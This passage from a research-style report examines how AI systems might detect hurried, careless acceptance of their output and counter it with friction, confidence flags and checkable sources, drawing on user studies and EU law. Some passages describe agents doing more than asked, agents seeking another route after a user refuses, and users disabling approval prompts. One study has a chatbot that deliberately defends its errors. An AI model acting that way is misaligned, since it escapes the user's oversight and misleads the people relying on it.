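| Editing | Scrolled quickly to obvious places and pasted long passages | Made small changes at precise points | Summary |
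| Hesitating | Paused, then wrote and revised follow-up questions | Did not show this pattern | Ranking |

The hesitation pattern is the hardest for a detector to handle. The nine people who showed it seem to have suspected a mistake and questioned the chatbot, but they gave in when it defended its errors, as instructed. One participant said "it convinced me". A detector that treated pauses and follow-up questions as signs of careful checking would have missed these people.

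Liu and colleagues had too little data to train a detector, so they report no accuracy figure. No pattern distinguished people in all three tasks. Everyone worked under the same time limit, so the study can't show which behaviours come from hurrying.

The researchers also warn that people may accept a plausible answer quickly for different reasons. Some may be managing limited time on a difficult task. Novices may not know enough to recognise an error, and unmotivated people may be doing the minimum. Fast acceptance can also be reasonable, such as when the task is easy or the user is an expert who can see at a glance that the output is right.

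Like a small edit distance, unedited copying may just mean that the output was good. Padmakumar and colleagues' offloading score could be another signal, but calculating it requires a recording of the user's screen.

### Open tasks

An assistant with access to the rest of the user's computer could count open documents, unanswered messages and switches between windows, and infer a high workload from a high count. This measure is crude because some people habitually keep many browser tabs open, and some sources of pressure, such as a waiting patient, don't appear on the screen.

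Switching between windows can also be a sign of checking. Liu and colleagues logged switches away from the chatbot as a sign that people were using other tools. Their participants had to search online to catch the false details about Copenhagen. To tell an overloaded user from a careful one, the assistant would have to know what was in the other window, which is much more intrusive than counting switches. Liu and colleagues did not test how well such counts identify overload. The adaptive automation for Army pilots combined information about current tasks with heart rate and pupil size.

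### Typing and mouse movements

According to *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability* (2021), listeners in the late nineteenth century could recognise individual telegraph operators by the pattern of their taps. Researchers have since tried to infer how a person feels from the timing of their keystrokes and the speed and path of their mouse. The same paper mentions earlier classifiers that identified states including nervousness and tiredness with 77% to 88% accuracy.

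Stress may affect how people move a computer mouse. In *Tracking stress via the computer mouse*, Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021) describe a theory that stress activates the muscles and makes their movements more variable. In *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress*, Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2021) tested whether stressed office workers trade accuracy for speed when they move the mouse.

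In a promising early study described by Freihaut and colleagues, Pimenta and others used 24 people's mouse activity during classwork to predict how tired they said they were, with 81% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people reported being tired. If they did so three-quarters of the time, a program that always answered "tired" would be 75% accurate.

*An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* tested mouse and keyboard data in a simulated office. Its best models reached an F1 score of 0.625 out of 1 for perceived stress. The F1 score combines the share of cases a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. Heart data appeared to work less well. *Swiss researchers use typing, mouse clicks to detect office stress* (2023), a news report on research at ETH Zurich, also described typing and mouse use as better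 signs of stress than heart rate.

Larger and more realistic studies have been less encouraging. Freihaut and colleagues randomly assigned 994 people to a high-stress or low-stress version of an online experiment. The high-stress group did a shape-counting task that was slightly too hard for most people, and believed it was a test related to intelligence. The two groups reported different levels of stress, but the researchers found no clear difference in how they used the mouse, with either standard statistics or machine learning.

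*One does not fit all* followed 36 office employees for eight weeks and compared their mouse, keyboard and heart data with the stress they reported. The researchers judged their predictions by how well they correlated with reported stress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking.

| Model | Correlation with reported stress |
|---|---|
| Trained on other employees | 0.078 |
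| Trained on the same employee, mouse and keyboard only | 0.188 |
| Trained on the same employee, best combination of model and data | 0.296 |

Even the best correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranking of reported stress (0.296² ≈ 0.088). That correlation may also be too high, because the researchers found it after trying several kinds of model and sets of data. To make even this weak estimate of stress, an assistant would need a record of each user's typing and mouse use, along with regular reports of how stressed they felt. Stress is also not the same as hurry, overload or careless acceptance.

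### Eye and body sensors

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long, so it comes closest to showing whether they read something. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) tested an assistant that used this information to work out what help a reader needed. Participants rated the accuracy of its analysis at 5.50 on average, compared with 4.31 for a version without eye tracking, and 23 of 36 preferred its summary to the other version's. But the difference in accuracy ratings disappeared for more difficult paragraphs, perhaps because both versions picked out the same passages.

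These ratings show that people found the analysis convincing, not that it was right. Gaze also can't show what a person understood.

Rules for cars offer a useful comparison for detecting fatigue. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets standards for systems that warn drowsy drivers. They analyse driving instead of the driver's body, looking for signs such as fewer small steering corrections, more large and sudden ones, and more drifting within the lane. A system can pass by detecting an average of just over 40% of the episodes in which test drivers were drowsy, or 35% on an open road. The acceptance criteria set no limit on false alarms. The Commission says it chose a realistic standard partly because of the technology's "relative immaturity". In March 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a proposal based on the EU regulation,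 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Fatigue is probably harder for an assistant to detect than for a car. On a motorway, good driving hardly changes from minute to minute, so a drowsy driver's drifting stands out. The Commission exempted slow vehicles partly because steering in towns changes too much for the available technology to assess. Office work is more like driving in a town, because a person's typing changes whenever they switch from writing to editing or reading.

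### How many flags would be right

Even a fairly accurate detector of careless acceptance would often raise false alarms, because most acceptances may be careful. Suppose users accept 1,000 outputs, 100 of them carelessly. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% would correctly flag 80 of the 100 careless acceptances, but it would also flag 135 of the 900 careful ones.

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
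|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 765 | 785 |

Only 80 of the 215 flags are right, or 37%. If *b* is the share of acceptances that are careless, the general formula is:

share of flags that are right = *b* × sensitivity / [*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity)]

If only 2% of acceptances were careless, the same detector's flags would be correct about 10% of the time. For 80% of its flags to be correct when 10% of acceptances are careless, the detector would need a specificity of about 98%.

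A careless acceptance does harm only if the output is wrong. If 5% of outputs are wrong, about four of the 80 careless acceptances the detector catches contain an error. The detector would therefore interrupt users 215 times to flag about four wrong outputs that they hadn't properly checked.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to respond to each flag. In the earlier example, a full check took 10 minutes and saved an average of 18, while a short check took 3 minutes and saved 9. Suppose that every flag leads to a check, and that rechecking a careful acceptance finds nothing new. Full checks would take 2,150 minutes and save 1,440, so the detector would waste time overall. Short checks would take 645 minutes and save 720. A detector this inaccurate is useful only if the response to a flag is quick, or if the system reserves flags for outputs where an error would be very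 harmful.

False flags may also make later flags less effective, if users learn to dismiss them as people do with frequent false alarms.

### Privacy and the EU's rule on inferring emotions

Data that help an assistant notice careless acceptance could also help an employer rank or discipline staff. A worker who knew this might wait a minute and then accept each draft without reading it, so reply time would no longer show who was checking.

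The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. The Act's *Recital 44* cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, including their limited reliability. The weak results for typing and mouse data support that concern.

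The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace does not cover fatigue detection. The Act's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from its definition, and gives the example of detecting fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the same exclusion to the workplace ban.

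The guidelines treat stress differently. An employer may not use a digital assistant to measure workers' anxiety from their stress levels, or to measure their boredom, unless stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, such as in work with dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to assess performance. The exception covers only the protection of life and health, so a hospital might be able to argue for it in some cases, but a software company worried about bugs could not.

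The European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, but counts typing rhythm as biometric. An assistant may therefore infer stress from the words a worker writes without breaking this rule, but not from how the worker types them. The ban would not cover inferring tiredness from the same keystrokes, but that distinction is hard to apply if a detector can't reliably tell a tired person from a stressed one.

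The Act does not list hurry or workload among its examples of emotions. A system that only records that someone pasted 400 words after ten seconds infers no emotion, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a program that infers a worker's inattention from eye movements. The Commission reads "emotions" broadly, and one of its examples of a prohibited use is inferring students' interest and attention with an emotion recognition system.

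Outside workplaces and education, the EU AI Act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk instead of prohibiting it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the ban doesn't cover may still break other laws, such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The rules for drowsiness warning systems in cars suggest a less intrusive design. These systems must be able to work without biometric information, and may continuously record and keep only the data they need, within a closed system. An assistant could calculate reading speed on the user's own device, use the result to decide whether to intervene, and then delete it without sending anything to the employer.

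## Adding steps that slow acceptance

Detecting a rushed user is only worthwhile if the assistant can then do something that helps. One possibility is friction, a deliberate step or delay that makes accepting AI output slower or more effortful. Cognitive forcing is friction that requires the user to think first. For the doctor with the drafted reply about blood-pressure tablets, the main forms would work like this:

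- Answering first: the doctor types a short answer to the patient's question, then sees the AI's draft and decides which to send. If the two disagree, the doctor has a reason to open the record.
- A forced wait: the draft appears after a delay, or appears at once with the "send" button locked for some seconds.
- Advice on request: the inbox shows only the patient's message until the doctor clicks for a draft.
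- A required reason: before sending, the doctor has to answer a question about the draft, such as what dose it assumes.
- A confirmation: the software asks the doctor to confirm an action that is costly or hard to undo, such as changing a prescription.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer and giving a reason are the only steps that require any thought, and a hurried doctor can type almost anything to get past them. A wait gives the doctor time to check the AI's answer but no incentive to do so. Confirming takes one click, which can become automatic.

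### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the first three forms. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

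| Choice of ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with friction | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Adding friction cut overreliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. For the complete decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

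Total accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that friction also made people less accurate on meals where the AI was right. By a rough calculation from these averages, they chose the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals if they saw the AI's suggestion at once, and in about 67% with friction. The three forms of friction did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which works best.

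Participants rated the versions with friction as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked those versions slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that relied on user ratings might therefore choose a design that leads users to accept more of the AI's errors.

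Friction may also help some people more than others. Among participants who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, friction reduced overreliance on the ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that friction could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is limited, because falls of 20 and 13 points are not very different, and both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

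### Tests with language models

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured how friction affects the use of good and bad advice from a language model. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in pictures. Everyone answered first and then saw advice from GPT-4o. Some saw advice without the final answer, which they had to work out from the reasoning. Others saw the full advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it.

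The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. "Bad advice" here means advice that was no better than that answer.

| | Full advice | Final answer removed | Reminder to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed bad advice | 56% | 37% | 44% |
| Logic: followed good advice | 66% | 58% | 71% |
| Estimates: moved towards bad advice | 85% | 57% | 78% |
| Estimates: moved towards good advice | 91% | 67% | 91% |

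Removing the final answer from the advice made people follow bad advice less often in both tasks. In the estimation task, they also followed good advice much less often. Their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) was about 0.30 with the full advice and 0.26 without the answer, so they became less willing to use the advice but no better at judging it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took over their first answer. In the logic task, d′ rose from about 0.26 to 0.53, but the study's own measure of appropriate reliance did not improve significantly.

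The reminder worked better in the logic task, where it significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice and added little time. It had no clear effect on whether people moved towards bad estimates. Each person answered only four questions, so they had little chance to get used to the reminder.

The evidence for requiring users to give a reason is weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one step of the plan, a second had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed, and a third had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

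People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and the paper's abstract describes that question as the most effective at reducing overreliance. But they differed significantly only from the group with the what-if question, not from the control group. After the researchers adjusted for the task and participants' traits, the result reversed, and people who answered the question about assumptions were less likely than the control group to judge the output correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either question works better than a "Proceed" button. Users thought the what-if question was more helpful, although the people who answered it overrelied the most.

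Cognitive forcing has also failed in at least one professional field. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked least well for people with a low need for cognition, which somewhat supports the concern that the benefits are uneven.

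### What survives a deadline

The earlier inequality shows when a forced wait should lead to more checking. If the user has to wait *w* minutes anyway, a check that takes *t* minutes adds only *t* − *w* minutes, so the user weighs its benefit against λ(*t* − *w*) instead of λ*t*. In the earlier example, a user who bears half of the loss from an error personally gains 9 minutes from a 10-minute check, and so skips it when there is no forced wait. A two-minute wait reduces the added time to 8 minutes, so the user checks, which saves 18 minutes in total.

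If a deadline doubles the value of a minute, the remaining cost of checking is 16. The user then waits two minutes and accepts the output unchecked, which wastes scarce time. A busy user may also work on another task during the wait, and then the wait doesn't reduce the cost of checking.

Answering first seems to have helped more under a deadline in the larger alien-puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. It reduced acceptance of bad advice by 15 percentage points with a timer and 5 without one, and the smaller reduction could have been due to chance.

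It also cost more time under the deadline, adding 14 seconds per puzzle instead of 3. Accuracy scores under time pressure were about the same either way (0.76 with friction and 0.74 without). These averages imply the following results for a 20-minute session with timers:

| | Advice with the puzzle | Advice after own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles finished | 29 | 22 |
| Total score | 22 | 17 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 7 | 4 |

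Answering first would thus prevent about three acceptances of bad advice but lose about five points' worth of work. That could be a good exchange if a bad recommendation is dangerous and the unfinished cases can wait until tomorrow. In an emergency department, the patients nobody has seen may suffer most. Swaroop and colleagues also point out that the puzzles were unfamiliar, so participants may already have been thinking carefully. Friction could have a larger effect on work that people do out of habit.

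Under a deadline, added steps can also lead people to reject good advice. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, all participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and they followed it less when they had less time to consider it. In the study by Zhi and colleagues, getting the chatbot late did not help hurried essay writers.

Hurried people may also avoid the friction altogether. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six versions that added friction, and without AI. One version asked for the user's own answer first, and another hid its reply again after 15 seconds. A paragraph took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot. Every version with friction took longer on average than writing without AI, so a person in a hurry had reason to stop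 using the chatbot.

The slowest version accepted only prompts of at least 20 words and limited the reply to about half the length of the prompt. One participant got past the limit by adding strings of repeated letters and another by pasting in the chatbot's earlier text, neither of which required more thought. Participants felt more ownership of what they wrote with all six versions, and remembered more of it with most of them. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people accepted fewer errors.

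Programmers can often turn off steps that slow acceptance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and found that 80 involved actions that went ahead without the user's review. Some users choose a "YOLO mode", which allows every action, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of confirmation requests in a session. Frequent requests can therefore lead users to turn off confirmation entirely, though the reports do not show how common this is among all users.

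### Friction for some outputs only

An assistant can avoid much of this delay by pausing only when a user seems most likely to be accepting an output carelessly. The detector of careless acceptance described earlier flagged 215 of 1,000 acceptances. A 10-second pause on all 1,000 would take about 167 minutes in total, while pausing only on the flagged ones would take about 36. Selective pauses would miss 20 of the 100 careless acceptances, but users would have less reason to switch them off.

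Stakes are the easiest trigger because the software only has to identify what an action does, not detect the user's state. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone, and that hard-to-reverse actions should require stronger warnings or extra confirmation. The study did not test this recommendation. But several participants described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions, so there may be no request for the user to refuse. When a user does refuse, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

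Software companies already reduce the number of approval requests in several ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage, cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. Other products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The paper describes screening actions by risk as the only approach that could combine few requests with high security, and says that no product used it yet. By August, Anthropic had made an automated check of broadly this kind the default in Claude Code.

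A system can also add a step when the AI is likely to be wrong. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 100 people answer multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with the option to click to see a language model's answer. Participants first took a short quiz. In the friction group, people who had beaten the model in a subject had to click a second time to see its answers in that subject. The second button compared their score with the model's and asked whether they really wanted to see its answer.

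People in the friction group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. But they also looked less often in biology, where the extra click never appeared because nobody had done well enough on the quiz. The message may have lowered their opinion of the model in general or raised their opinion of themselves. Friction aimed at a model's weak subjects can therefore discourage people from using it in its strong ones. Collins and colleagues measured how often people looked at answers but did not measure how often they accepted a wrong one.

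In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason ran the most extensive tests of an adaptive system, changing the AI's behaviour according to how much the user trusted it. Each participant solved 30 problems. A group of doctors made diagnoses, and the other participants answered school science questions. For each problem, they answered, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the right one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower.

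When a user's trust was above 8, the system either showed reasons why its answer might be wrong or made the user wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer. Both responses reduced overreliance at those moments. In a further test, 60 people used a real language model, and half had a version that adapted to their trust. At moments of high trust, people switched to the model's wrong answers 42% of the time with the adaptive version and 56% without it. When trust was below 5, the adaptive version gave reasons supporting its answer, and people rejected good advice 44% of the time instead of 65%. Unlike removing the final answer, the adaptive version made people more willing to accept good advice as well as less willing to accept bad advice.

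The system depended on information that few real assistants have. Users rated their trust after every problem and always learned the right answer. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the session history instead, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with users' ratings, and no method detected high trust reliably. The system would also not slow down a user who distrusts the AI but accepts its answer to save time.

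An assistant that holds back its advice on some problems may also make people less critical of its advice on others, at least when they are not in a hurry. In the alien-puzzle experiment without timers, people who received early advice on only some of the puzzles accepted it more often when it was bad than people who received early advice on every puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, in which people rely more on help they see less often. They did not find it under time pressure.

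### Keeping warnings noticeable

Any form of friction that repeats becomes less effective as people get used to it. This habituation may be one reason Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command less often after many approval requests. The researchers who tested the reminder to verify expect its effect to fade too. They suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely, or working it into the conversation in different ways so that it is less predictable. Varied wording may get people to look again, but they still have a reason to ignore warnings if most are false alarms.

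*Adjust for Trust* provides some evidence that rarer warnings work better. One group saw reasons to doubt the AI's answer with every problem, and another saw them only when their trust was high. At moments of high trust, the constant warnings helped less. With an overconfident AI, they gave worse results than no warning at all. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine the reasons less closely when they always see them. However, each group had only 20 or 30 people, and constant warnings may also change which users come to trust the AI highly, so the groups may not have been comparable at those moments. The experiment also did not test the 10-second pause on every problem, so it can't show whether rarer pauses work better.

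Users also need to understand a warning once they notice it. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval request did not give users enough information to judge the action. Requests usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Even a user who reads that request slowly and carefully can't tell whether it is safe.

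## Flagging uncertainty and making output easier to check

As an alternative to slowing people down, an assistant can show how likely each output is to be wrong, so that they know where to focus their checking, or it can make outputs quicker to check. For the doctor with the blood-pressure message, the assistant might flag the dose in the draft as uncertain, or it might display the colleague's note from last week beside the sentence about the dose.

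In the earlier inequality, a flag changes the user's estimate of p, the chance of an error, while a quicker check lowers t, the time a check takes. The user under a deadline skips every full check because a check saves 18 minutes on average but takes 10, and the deadline makes those 10 minutes worth 20. Suppose the assistant flags 20 of every 100 outputs, and 17% of the flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. Checking a flagged output then saves about 61 minutes on average, so the user checks those and skips the others. If the assistant instead cuts the checking time to 4 minutes, the user checks everything. The table shows the results for 100 outputs, five of them wrong, assuming a check still catches 60% of errors.

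| | Outputs checked | Minutes spent | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags | 20 | 200 | 2 |
| Quicker checks | 100 | 400 | 3 |
| Both | 20 | 80 | 2 |

Flags can also make people check less when they are not in a hurry. With no deadline and no flags, this user would check all 100 outputs and catch three errors. Flags would lead the user to skip the 80 unflagged outputs and catch only two. In this example, saving 800 minutes is worth missing one more error, but only if the flags are as accurate as the user believes.

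### Showing an aid's reasoning

Tatasciore and Loft tested whether showing an aid's reasoning protects people from the effects of a deadline. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice between two uninhabited vehicles. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately, caught fewer of the aid's errors and reported a higher workload. Showing the reasoning helped them use the advice more accurately but did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit.

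Twelve seconds was probably a tight limit, since people in the later study by Tatasciore and colleagues took about 11 seconds on average to decide correctly in a very similar task. Hurried participants may have had too little time to read the reasoning properly. Showing the reasoning could still be worthwhile, because a hurried person may do better with it than without it.

The later study measured the benefit in more detail. The aid's fuller display showed which environmental factors, such as rain, had changed a vehicle's score and by how much.

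| | Basic display | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

People became better at telling right advice from wrong, but only because they accepted more of the right advice. They caught hardly any more errors and became more inclined to agree with the aid. When the aid overlooked a factor, the factor's symbol was missing from the graph, so people had to compare the graph with the map to notice. This may partly explain why they caught so few extra errors.

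Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found the same pattern when they pooled six experiments on this task. They also tried letting participants choose when to see the full reasoning, but this did not improve their decisions. Participants opened it on only 41% of missions, and 33 of the 161 never did. They opened it more for missions they thought difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more money.

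The aid's reliability also matters. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. A fuller explanation of the aid's reasoning reduced how often people rejected good advice from the less reliable aid, but not how often they accepted bad advice from the more reliable one. An assistant that is usually right is more like the more reliable aid, and its users probably have less reason to study an explanation.

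An explanation can lead people to check advice less often. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the advice with a calculator for a small penalty. Those who saw more of the aid's reasoning verified less, and their decisions were no more accurate. But the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes a study in which showing more of the reasoning made people better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

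Urging people to be careful seems to help less than showing them the reasoning behind the advice. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever participants' trust in the aid was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but showing the reasoning did.

### Confidence labels

About half of the participants in the 2024 study also saw the confidence labels described earlier. The labels were accurate by design: advice labeled "somewhat" confident was right 60% of the time, and advice labeled "highly" confident was right 90% of the time. But people with labels did no better overall than people without them. Those with labels accepted 89% of right advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for those without.

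People paid attention to the labels, agreeing more with highly confident advice and less with the rest, but the two effects roughly cancelled out. The labels gave people a reason to check the advice but didn't make checking easier, and people took longer to make a correct decision when the aid was only somewhat confident (12.0 seconds instead of 10.3).

Labels can help more when they better separate good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots who saw an icing aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule with that aid, although it discarded some correct advice.

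A simple rule like that could be especially useful to someone who is too busy to check. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier studies where graded alarms helped, people were also doing a second task. They suggest that people with less time to verify advice may depend more on confidence labels. Their own participants had only one task, so labels may help busy people more than the study suggests.

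### Uncertainty in chatbot answers

A chatbot can express doubt in words, as a percentage or by highlighting part of its answer. The wording seems to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which people relied less on wrong answers containing the phrase "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

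Villavicencio and colleagues compared different displays in an experiment with 192 people. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions after reading a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for four of them. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

- a single percentage for the whole answer,
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each,
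- or red shading on words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% |
| Single percentage | 77% | 55% |
| Argument diagram | 82% | 52% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Shading increased overall agreement from 67% to 73%. The small differences in how well people told right answers from wrong ones could be due to chance. A second set of estimates in the same paper differs from these main ones by up to 4.5 percentage points but shows the same pattern.

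Shading the words to which a model assigned low probability may reassure people about the words left unshaded. It is also a poor guide to errors, because a model can assign low probability to each of two harmless synonyms and high probability to a wrong dose. Some participants said the shading showed them what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

The diagram led people to check less. They opened a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web in 25% instead of 34%. But they did not accept more wrong answers. The diagram may have made up for the missing checks, or those checks may have caught few errors anyway. The questions were hard for people without medical training, and one participant who reported checking carefully still got only half of them right.

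The experiment had no deadline, so it does not show how hurried people would use these displays. The researchers also deliberately left the model's estimates uncorrected, because current chatbots tend to be overconfident. More accurate estimates might have worked better.

### How well models know when they are wrong

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

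Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, while their average accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so an uncertainty flag based on their stated confidence would be least reliable on hard questions, where people most need it.

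ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found large differences between 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser.

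More recent models also differ from one another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis M. Sánchez (2026) gave six models 41 questions about simulated financial documents, three times each. The table uses results from the condition in which the models had to find the relevant documents among irrelevant ones. It shows what would happen if an assistant flagged every answer with a stated confidence below 90%, and it leaves out answers that had no confidence number.

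| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 5 of 123 | 37 of 118 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 4 of 26 | 14 of 23 |
| Unflagged answers that were wrong | 22 of 118 (19%) | 9 of 81 (11%) |
| Average confidence in unflagged answers | 98% | 94% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the flag would miss most errors. A user who believed the 98% figure would put the chance of an error at 2% and skip a full check even without a deadline, as in the earlier example. At the true error rate of 19%, that check would save about 67 minutes. The flag would work better with Fable 5, but it would still miss more than a third of the wrong answers.

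These figures probably make the models look more overconfident than they were, because the automatic grader marked some right answers as wrong. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. That share fell to about 50% after the grading was provisionally corrected.

Overconfidence can be much worse on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of resolving. Its average estimate for the 87 conjectures counted was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). These estimates were forecasts about future work, not confidence in finished answers. Choosing only problems with high estimates also tends to select those whose estimates are too high.

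The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. A developer could correct confidence scores like these by checking how often the model had been right at each score in the past. That would help much less with GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about the financial documents, because nearly all of them had about the same score.

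A model's internal activity may also indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates accuracy from this activity and adjusts the stated confidence to match. The method improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

### Why accurate flags can still fail

A flag that appears on every output doesn't help people choose what to check. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to a birthday message and a prescription. People who get used to it may also overlook a more specific warning that looks the same.

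A flag can also take too long to read, and people have to read it on every output where it appears, including the many that are right. Primary care doctors have about 36 seconds per inbox message, so a ten-second explanation of the draft's uncertainty would use more than a quarter of that time. Explanations of what the automation was doing also added to Army aviators' workload. A short mark on the doubtful sentence, with the details one click away, would take less time, although the vehicle experiments suggest that many people would not click.

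Flags can create false confidence in whatever they leave unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, notes that readers may assume the system has checked the rest. This is most dangerous with methods that measure doubt by generating several answers and seeing whether they agree. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the answers agree and the mistake gets a low uncertainty score.

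### Making the check cheaper

A source beside each claim can save the user a search, but only if it leads to the exact passage that supports the claim. Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which a model can attach to anything, from a "receipt", which a reader can open and compare with the claim. In an example from his own work, Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results but made three false statements about the design of his study. Someone who checked only the tables would have had good reason to trust the rest, so one source for a whole answer is not enough.

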